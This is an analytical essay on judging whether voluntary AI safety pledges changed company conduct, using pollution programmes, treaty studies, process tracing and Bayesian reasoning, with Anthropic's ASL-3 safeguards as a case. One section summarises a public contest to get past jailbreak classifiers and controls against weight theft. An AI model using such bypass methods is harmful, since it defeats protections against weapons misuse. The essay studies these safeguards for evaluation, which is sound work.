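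Even perfect scores for compliance would not show what the pledge changed. The team's automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. OpenAI's bug bounty, which opened that April, could therefore count towards a promise the company made in July.

Someone could make a before-and-after comparison by using archived web pages to score the same companies as they were in March 2023. Finding a comparison group would be harder. Mistral AI and xAI did not sign the White House commitments, but both started in 2023, so they have no earlier record. Apple could serve as a non-signatory until it signed in July 2024, but it is only one company, and its business is unlike that of most AI developers.

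### The rush to publish before Paris

The Seoul commitments are easier to study because the promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, and outsiders can see when each company published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed in May 2024, so the signed pledge could not have caused them to publish their first ones, though it could have affected whether they kept or improved them. Google's case is slightly less clear, since its framework appeared the same month as the summit and the company presumably knew what it was about to sign.

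Many of the others waited until the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. If the five companies had been equally likely to publish in any of the nine months between the summits, the chance that all five published in the last one would be about one in 59,000.

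The deadline is the obvious explanation, but the summit itself probably mattered too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks, so they did not need to publish a first one to meet the deadline. Yet around the same time, Google DeepMind released an updated framework and OpenAI released an update on its progress. Companies like having something to announce at a summit, whether or not they promised it.

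Of the thirteen original signatories that started without a framework, seven had published one by December 2025. The pledge therefore raised the share with a framework by at most 54 percentage points, assuming none of the seven would have published one otherwise. The true effect is smaller if, for example, Microsoft would have followed OpenAI and Google anyway.

Two of the other six are borderline cases, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

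For some companies, the pledge may only have changed when they published a safety framework. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. If a company covered by the law would otherwise have waited for it, the Seoul pledge brought publication forward by about eleven months. Earlier publication could still be useful, especially if the company released several models during those months.

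Wildeford took the flurry of frameworks as a sign that the industry takes its voluntary commitments seriously. The frameworks are good evidence that companies took the publication deadline seriously, but much weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can produce a framework quickly by describing its existing practices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported a week or so after the summit that most signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although Meta had just published a framework and xAI a draft of one.

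If the frameworks changed conduct, the dates when companies started their safety practices should also cluster. Suppose Meta had been testing since early 2024 whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. Its framework would then have described an existing practice. If Meta instead ran its first such test in March 2025, the framework might have been the reason. The same check would work for security hires and delayed releases, though companies rarely publish those dates.

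### What happened when companies pledged to cut pollution

Economists know much more about voluntary promises to cut pollution, because many American factories must report their toxic releases every year. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

The EPA measured these cuts from 1988, so a factory could count reductions it made in 1989, before the programme existed, towards its target. Companies also had other reasons to reduce releases. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and companies expected new rules on hazardous air pollutants.

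Studies of the programme disagree about whether it worked, partly because they define participants differently. A parent company could join without all of its factories taking part. Bi and Khanna tracked which facilities took part and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect shrank in part of the analysis. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) (a different Khanna) also studied facilities, but only ones whose parent companies had joined. They found that releases fell, but participation was not the reason.

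An evaluator of AI pledges might similarly need to look at individual teams within a company. If Google signed a pledge, its main language-model team might follow it closely while a robotics team barely changed its work. Scoring only Google's flagship model would then overstate how much the pledge changed the company.

Another EPA programme, the Tox-Minus Initiative, suggests that an invitation alone can change what companies do. The programme focused on 100 large emitters. Researchers matched invited facilities with similar ones and compared their emissions from 2003 to 2012. Invited facilities cut their air emissions whether or not they joined. If the White House asks ten AI companies to sign a pledge and four refuse, those four may improve anyway because they know the government is watching. Using them as the comparison group would make the campaign look less effective than it was.

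#### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is a closer parallel to industry-led AI pledges. The main American chemical trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its codes described over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. No outside auditor checked them, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

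In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their line of business. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the programme worked, because the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier. They may have wanted help, or a respectable programme to point to if something went wrong.

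The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

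King and Lenox then compared 1987–1989 with 1990–1996, much as a difference-in-differences study would. After Responsible Care began, the industry as a whole improved faster, but the programme's members improved at about the same rate as before. This may be because the programme drew outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it had a useful effect on the companies that a normal comparison treats as unaffected.

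Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to deal with selection more directly. It uses what economists call an instrument, which is something that makes a company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant being studied. One instrument was the situation at the company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it already has to do some of the work. That makes its Louisiana plant more likely to be in the programme but does not directly make that plant cleaner. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

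In the final version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. An earlier version, with a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee, though some of its analyses found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution per employee. The exact size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced members' pollution.

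A similar instrument would be hard to find for AI pledges. A company might sign because it wants government contracts for its cloud business, but those contracts could also require better security. Even a good instrument would help little with only sixteen companies.

Evaluators should also be less sure that signatories are the more careful companies, given the example of Responsible Care. A lab with a poor safety record may be especially keen to sign because it has more to gain from looking responsible. Comparing it with a careful lab that didn't sign would understate the pledge's effect. And if signing reduced pressure from journalists and regulators, as Responsible Care may have done for its members, the pledge could make the lab's conduct worse.

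### Whether treaties change what countries do

Political scientists have argued about the same problem for decades. By the 1990s, many had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. Some concluded that enforcement mattered little and that most violations came from unclear wording or a lack of resources. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments might be signing treaties that required little of them.

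They imagined a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. What they would have done could be roughly estimated from what they were doing when they signed or, better, from where they were already heading. Many arms treaties looked shallow by this standard. An interim nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides improve their missiles. Countries had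 also made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts.

The scores for the White House commitments can give equal weight to large and small changes in what a company does. Companies earned one point for reporting what a model can do, which they all did for their customers anyway. They also earned one point for having a programme to detect insider threats, which would probably have been a larger change for most of them. An evaluator could give more weight to the indicators that went furthest beyond what each company was already doing.

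Downs and colleagues also used a simple model to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. The more they cut, the more either could gain by cheating. With the figures they chose, a treaty that cut tariffs by 5% would hold if cheating led to two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same reasoning, bad press might be enough to make a lab publish its test results, but not to make it give up a year's lead over its rivals.

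Later arms treaties were exceptions. They removed whole classes of missiles from Europe and made large cuts in other weapons, even though they had no provisions for enforcement. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is very hard to say what it would have done without the treaties.

#### The dispute over currency restrictions

The best statistical evidence concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday foreign transactions. In data covering up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, a raw gap of 50 percentage points.

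In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, after allowing for measurable differences between the countries. Von Stein pointed out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the change came before countries signed. The share of countries with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged this by urging governments to remove their restrictions before they signed.

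Comparing countries that signed with countries that didn't would then be like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. Some of the reasons countries signed, such as a government's commitment to open markets, also couldn't be measured directly. When von Stein used a model meant to account for these hidden differences, the estimated effect fell to about 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds later. They added that the treaty also deserves some credit if a government removes its restrictions because it plans to sign.

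Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. In von Stein's own model, allowing for hidden differences lowered the estimate by only about four points. Much of the remaining gap came from how the two models treated the time since a country had last imposed restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got results close to the original ones. But this kind of matching works only if the researchers have measured every difference that matters.

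Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) later reanalysed the case in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a method that allowed for hidden differences but made weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They found that the treaty both attracted countries that were ready to comply and changed what they did afterwards. The effect was smaller than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted longer.

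It took eighteen years and about 3,100 yearly observations to get that far. With sixteen AI companies and a few years of records, an evaluator cannot expect a statistical model to separate the companies that were ready to sign from those that the pledge changed. For example, Google published its safety framework in the same month that it signed at Seoul. An evaluator cannot tell from the dates alone whether Google signed because the framework was ready or finished the framework because it was about to sign.

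## Tracing whether a pledge caused a decision inside one company

With so few AI companies to compare, an evaluator may learn more by following a single decision closely. Political scientists call this process tracing. They list the possible explanations for one outcome, work out what evidence each would have left, such as memos, meetings and dates, and then look for it. Unlike a statistical comparison, process tracing can use a single memo or one person's recollection as evidence.

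Suppose a lab hires ten security engineers three months after pledging to improve its security. The pledge might have led to the hiring, but the lab might also have been reacting to a break-in, or filling posts it had budgeted for a year earlier. If the pledge was the cause, someone probably asked for the posts after hearing about it and cited it in the request. If the break-in was the cause, the new staff are probably working on the systems the attackers got into. If the lab had already planned the posts, they will be in last year's budget.

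### Four kinds of evidence

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence into four tests, according to what an investigator learns from finding it or failing to find it. Here they are for the claim that the pledge led to the hiring:

| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A press release credits the pledge | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
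| Hoop | Managers knew the pledge was coming before they approved the posts | The claim survives | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | An email in which a manager who had refused the posts approves them because of the pledge | The claim is nearly proved | The claim is somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Full and candid minutes of the only meeting that could have approved the posts, giving the pledge as the reason | The claim is proved and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

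The claim that a pledge caused a decision has to pass a hoop test, but many false claims pass too. Smoking-gun evidence comes close to proving the claim, but because managers don't write everything down, there may be none even when the claim is true. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, doubly decisive evidence, which would both confirm one explanation and rule out the others, is rarely available.

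Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider labels such as "hoop test" and "smoking gun" unnecessary, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They ask how much more likely the evidence would be if one explanation were true than if another were. A press release crediting the pledge is likely whether or not the pledge caused the decision, so it is weak evidence. They also want investigators to name each rival explanation, because "the pledge didn't cause it" covers too many possibilities to say how likely the evidence would be if it were true.

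Several causes can contribute to one decision. The break-in and the pledge may both have helped persuade the managers. To judge additionality, the evaluator has to ask whether the other causes would have led to the same decision without the pledge.

### Which sources to trust

Planning documents and budgets from before the decision are usually the best evidence, because the people who wrote them had to commit staff and money. They still need careful reading, because a manager who wants a safeguard for other reasons may cite the pledge to help win approval. If the same manager had asked for the money a year earlier without citing the pledge and had been refused, the pledge probably did lead to the later approval.

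Staff often know which argument changed someone's mind, but their testimony is limited because they forget things, see only part of the company, and have reputations to protect. If the first witness championed the project, an engineer who resented it is a more useful second witness than another supporter. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this person said X" and asking how likely the person would be to say X if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

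Company statements are weaker evidence, since a company gains by appearing to honour its pledges. They are more credible if the company made them before anyone asked about the pledge's effect, or if it admits something awkward in them.

Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a pledge caused a decision. Dates are often reliable and can rule out an explanation, but a company may introduce a safeguard in the same month as a new model, a new law and a rival's launch, so timing alone can't show whether the pledge was the cause.

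### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated on 22 May 2025, are a good case to practise on because there is some public evidence of most of these kinds. The RSP required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections covered theft of the model weights and, under the deployment standard, misuse by people with ordinary access to the model.

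Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the deployment standard, which required the company to show that its safeguards made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The standard had seven criteria, including several layers of defence, red-teaming, continued monitoring and quick repair of any weakness, but no numerical pass mark.

Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that this standard could reasonably be read in several ways. It took the standard to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon, but not to require blocking every harmful answer. In practice, that mostly meant making it much harder to find universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Universal jailbreaks matter because an amateur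 would probably need weeks of advice. The outcome to explain is therefore that they became harder to find.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check what the user sends and what the main model writes, and block dangerous material. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, had an AI model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past conversations for jailbreaks, paid outsiders to report them, and exempted some customers with a legitimate need after vetting them.

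The classifiers seem to have made a real difference. In a public contest against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. The classifiers in the released product were smaller and may have been easier to beat.

Anthropic activated these safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help with weapons, though it had not established that it could. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the RSP required the stronger standard for any model not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The company also called its decision a precaution. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not it had finished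 establishing the need.

### Karnofsky's testimony

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky claimed that Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. One of his two reasons is that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks.

The second is that an effective classifier was only part of the job. Engineers had to build it into the product and keep it running cheaply as the classifier and the product changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some of these people would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak because so many things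 had to go right.

The RSP made the goal clear to everyone, and Anthropic had an official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who followed decisions across the company that might affect that goal. Karnofsky's explanation is specific enough to check. If he is right, internal records should show teams changing their plans after that officer stepped in, or managers refusing exemptions because of the ASL-3 standard. Records of every team cooperating before anyone mentioned the policy would count against his explanation.

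Karnofsky was well placed to see this. He began advising Anthropic on the RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and advised teams on how to meet the ASL-3 standard. But he was partly assessing his own idea, which he had worked on with METR.

He also had a more immediate interest, because he was defending a new version of the RSP that relied on public goals without the old commitment to pause. The jailbreak work was his main example of a public goal succeeding. But he included doubts and criticisms that someone who only wanted to advertise the RSP would probably have left out.

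The phrase "something very much like the RSP" leaves open whether the policy had to be public. An unpublished policy with the same goal, official and management support might have worked just as well. In that case, the internal policy changed what Anthropic did, but the public promise added little. Karnofsky does think the prospect of public embarrassment helps. An evaluator could ask staff whether they worried more about outside critics or their own managers.

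### Would Anthropic have done it anyway?

#### Commercial motives

Anthropic had some commercial reasons not to build the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) says the first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points but still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. Most customers also gain nothing directly from a block on advice about biological weapons.

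But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company. Bloomberg Businessweek described its San Francisco billboards advertising "AI that you can trust". If terrorists used Claude to make a weapon, the damage to the business would be enormous. That risk could explain why Anthropic wanted some protection, but it is a less convincing explanation for safeguards that take a skilled attacker dozens of hours to defeat, because few customers would notice if they were much weaker.

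#### Staff values

Staff values are a more serious rival explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build what they considered a more responsible lab, and their concern about dangerous AI may have produced both the RSP and the classifiers. If so, the classifiers might have appeared without the RSP.

Anthropic's short delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 could be explained by its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or by its staff's own safety concerns. Days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Businessweek reports that the team offered to finish testing in 72 hours by working through the night, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay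 Amodei called "painful". Under the RSP, a worse result would have forced the company to strengthen its safeguards, weaken the model or hold it back, so managers had a reason to take the warning seriously. But people with the same worries might have delayed the release without any policy.

One way to separate the effect of a pledge from the effect of staff values is to compare how the company treated different models, because the staff and their values were the same. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard. This is consistent with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since Sonnet 4 had not come close to the ASL-3 threshold in tests. It is only modest evidence that the policy caused the difference, because sensible staff would probably protect the more dangerous model first even without it.

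Comparing risks that the RSP covers with risks that it doesn't would be more informative. The ASL-3 deployment measures cover only problems related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic's staff had built equally strong defences against another serious harm for which the RSP set no threshold, that would suggest they didn't need the policy to do such work. If proposals for such defences had stalled, that would support Karnofsky's account of what happens without a shared goal.

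#### Liability and the law

Fear of lawsuits would also give a company reason to stop its model from helping terrorists. But a cautious lawyer might have objected to publishing a report that said Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections against weapons misuse, and might have wanted the new classifiers on Sonnet 4 too. Neither point eliminates fear of lawsuits as an explanation, though, because a company can use published precautions to defend itself in court.

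New laws can explain only part of the activation. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from around that time, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI. The EU's duty to reduce serious risks took effect ten weeks after the activation, so Anthropic would soon have needed some safeguards there, but it is much less clear whether it would have needed ones this strong.

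Before the activation, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited outsiders to attack the new classifiers and said that the company had developed them to help meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. This is publicity, but it is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it well before Karnofsky argued that the RSP had made the difference.

#### Other labs

Bengio and colleagues reported that several other developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic would have done the same without the RSP, because some of those developers had safety frameworks of their own. OpenAI's framework scored almost the same as Anthropic's in SaferAI's review, so similar safeguards at the two companies could result from their frameworks or from a pressure that every leading lab felt.

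The more useful comparison is with labs whose frameworks were weaker. xAI builds some of the most capable models, but its framework scored less than half as high as Anthropic's. If xAI's safeguards against helping users with biological weapons were as hard to bypass as Anthropic's, the RSP would look much less important. If they were much easier to bypass, Karnofsky's claim would gain some support, though differences between the companies' staff and customers could also explain the gap. Mistral AI, which had published no framework, is a poorer comparison because its models were not among the most capable, so it had less reason to build such safeguards.

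For this comparison to be fair, the same outside testers would need to attack each company's model for the same number of hours. They would also need to find out whether the other labs had copied Anthropic.

The RSP probably led Anthropic to strengthen its jailbreak protection sooner than it otherwise would have. There is weaker support for the claim that Anthropic would never have reached this level without the RSP, because that claim relies mostly on Karnofsky's word and his colleagues cared about the same danger.

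### The more mixed record on security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights against most attackers, and the company says it introduced more than 100 new security controls. Karnofsky has mixed views of this work, and the details suggest different conclusions about different measures.

One control requires a second person to approve any employee's request for access to the weights. Anthropic had described this control in July 2023, two months before it published the RSP, so the idea cannot have come from the policy. The RSP may still have led the company to automate the control or apply it more widely. Anthropic says many of its other new controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, so it would probably have adopted many of them as it grew.

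Limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights is a better candidate for a new practice. The weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is easier to catch. Anthropic called this control unusual and experimental. Karnofsky says the RSP certainly led to more work on it, and he considers that work a reasonable bet.

He also says that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower bar without limiting outgoing data. The published standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it matches the lower bar. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic may have done its most distinctive security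 work because some people misunderstood the promise or wanted to exceed it.

The pledge may also have affected staffing. The standard anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work on security, and in May 2025 Anthropic reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles". That is just above the minimum, so managers may have hired until they reached it, or counted roles generously to get there. It could also be a coincidence. Monthly hiring figures with job titles would help show which explanation is right.

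### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence of different strengths. The evaluator starts with the probability that a claim is true before considering the new evidence, called the prior, and converts it to odds by dividing it by the probability that the claim is false. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

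An evaluator might assess the claim that Anthropic's models would have been much easier to jailbreak in May 2025 without the RSP. If they think staff values and commercial motives would probably have led to similar protections anyway, they might start by giving the claim a 30% probability, which is odds of about 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). These numbers are invented to show the method.

The evaluator then reads Karnofsky's testimony. Perhaps there is an 80% chance he would say this if it were true, and a 40% chance he would say it even if it were false, because he believes in such policies. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 0.86 and the probability to 46%.

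Suppose someone then finds a 2024 planning document in which managers move engineers onto the classifiers because the next model might reach ASL-3. The evaluator puts the chance of such a document existing and turning up at 50% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the odds to 4.3 and the probability to 81%.

A sceptical evaluator might discount the testimony:

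| Likelihood ratio for the testimony | Probability after the testimony | Probability after the planning document |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 76% |
| 1 (no weight at all) | 30% | 68% |

This calculation assumes that the document is independent of Karnofsky's account. If he had helped to write it, or had relied on it for his account, finding it would be less surprising after hearing from him. Fairfield and Charman stress that each new item must be judged in light of the earlier ones. If the overlap cut the document's ratio from 5 to 2, the final probability would be 63% instead of 81%.

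A failed search is also evidence against the claim. Suppose the evaluator gives the testimony a likelihood ratio of 2, then gets full access to Anthropic's files and finds no such document. If the chance of finding nothing is 50% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, the probability that the claim is true falls from 46% to 32%. This applies only if someone has searched. Anthropic's failure to publish an internal plan is very weak evidence, because companies rarely publish such plans.

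The final estimate also depends on the starting one. The same two pieces of evidence would move an evaluator from 10% to 53%, or from 60% to 94%. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and they suggest reserving the word "decisive" for evidence with a combined ratio of about 1,000, compared with only 10 here. Writing the numbers down still helps two people see where they disagree. In this example, ignoring Karnofsky lowers the final estimate from 81% to 68%, while doing without the planning document lowers it to 46%, so an evaluator with limited time should look for the document before arguing about how far to trust him.

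## What happens when keeping a promise becomes costly

Internal documents can show why a company acted on a pledge, but many if-then commitments have never required anyone to act. An evaluator can test these commitments only when the company would lose sales, time or its lead over a rival by keeping them.

### The binding-case test

The effect of an if-then commitment depends on how likely its condition is to arise, and on how much the pledge changes what the company does once it has:

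effect = probability of the trigger × (probability of the action with the pledge − probability of the action without it)

Suppose a lab promises to delay releasing any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until strong safeguards are ready. The lab has a 30% chance of building such a model within three years. If it does, it has a 70% chance of delaying the release with the pledge and a 40% chance without it. The pledge therefore adds 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 9 percentage points, to the chance that the lab builds such a model and delays its release.

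Years of easy compliance are almost no evidence of whether a lab will keep a promise when doing so is costly. Suppose a lab has promised to delay any model that its tests find dangerous, and an evaluator thinks the lab is equally likely to be firm, with a 90% chance of keeping a costly promise, or weak, with a 20% chance. Either kind of lab would release a model if its tests found nothing dangerous, so after ten such releases the odds are still even. If tests find the eleventh model dangerous and the lab delays it, the probability that the lab is firm rises to 82%. If the lab releases it anyway, the probability falls to 11%.

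A lab might have accepted a costly delay even without its pledge, so an evaluator still needs a comparison, such as a rival lab that faced the same danger but had made no promise.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always make a promise hard to keep. Anthropic had been working on its ASL-3 safeguards for months before it needed them, so it could activate them and release Claude Opus 4 on the same day. Keeping the promise would have been much harder if the safeguards had not been ready.

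The company usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers a promise, and when keeping the promise would hurt the company, managers have a reason to decide that the model hasn't. The company can also rewrite the promise before acting against it. If a lab deletes a clause in March and in May does what the clause prohibited, a compliance scorecard will show no broken promise. An evaluator should therefore keep a copy of every version, and judge the company by the text in force a year earlier as well as by the current one.

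### Promises that competed with products

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, but the team apparently never received it. The promise was unconditional, but keeping it meant giving up chips that OpenAI could use to train and run its products. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he did not explain the shortfall.

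The promise covered four years but didn't specify how much computing power the team would get in each, so until OpenAI dissolved the team, the company could have argued that most of it would come later. Anyone who wanted to check the promise early would have needed to know how much the team had received after, say, six months.

OpenAI broke this promise, but the promise may still have had some effect. If the team received 5% and would have received 2% without the pledge, then the pledge added three percentage points, even though the total was fifteen points less than promised. Nobody outside the company knows the real figures.

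Promises to publish safety reports are much easier to keep, requiring mostly some staff time and perhaps a later launch. Companies still fell short of them in 2025. In late March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report, called a model card. Google described that first release as experimental and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report. A spokesperson said none was coming because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

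Whether OpenAI broke its 2023 White House promise of public reports depends on what the "current" frontier means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the promise almost certainly covered GPT-4.1, which outperformed some of OpenAI's later models on certain tests, particularly in programming. If the frontier moves with each release, which is the reading OpenAI's explanation relies on, the company owed no report on GPT-4.1.

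These cases matter beyond paperwork because a company that interprets an easy promise narrowly when it is in a hurry will be under much more pressure to do the same with one that is hard to keep. But a missing report on a modest model is weak evidence about how the company would treat a dangerous model, which more of its staff would be watching.

### Changing the text before it applies

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its RSP on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The earlier version required the company's security to stop its own employees, among others, from stealing model weights. The new version dropped this requirement for sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic had kept the earlier standard, it might have had to delay the release or admit that it fell short.

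The timing looks bad, but the new standard may have been more sensible. If Karnofsky is right that the wider standard was unrealistic and that staff disagreed about whether it applied, the company was partly clearing up confusion. It could have done that a year earlier, when no release depended on the answer, and critics would have had much less reason for suspicion.

OpenAI made a broader change on 15 April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which had limited releases to "medium" risk or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The revised framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI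 also promised to confirm that the situation had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Such a clause makes OpenAI's conduct depend on the least careful company with a comparable model. There is a reasonable argument for it, since withholding dangerous help may protect few people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But every lab can make that argument. Suppose three labs have equally dangerous models and each promises to hold back unless another goes first. If one releases its model, the other two may follow, and each could say that its own release added little to the risk.

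In the formula, the clause lowers the probability that OpenAI acts after the trigger, and it does so when acting would put OpenAI at the greatest competitive disadvantage. The size of the reduction depends on who decides whether overall risk has increased, and OpenAI makes that decision under its own framework.

The revision also improved some things. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

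### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026, is the most disputed revision of any safety framework. Williams and Freund compared it with the earlier text:

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such promise |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
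| Protecting weights from governments | Required at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | An argument that risks were acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Work towards goals in a public roadmap, at a higher threshold |
| Reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

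Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government for regulation.

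Anthropic's main explanation was that no company can keep the risk low on its own. It said that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This explanation would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, but by 2026 the company was much closer to having to keep it.

#### The critics

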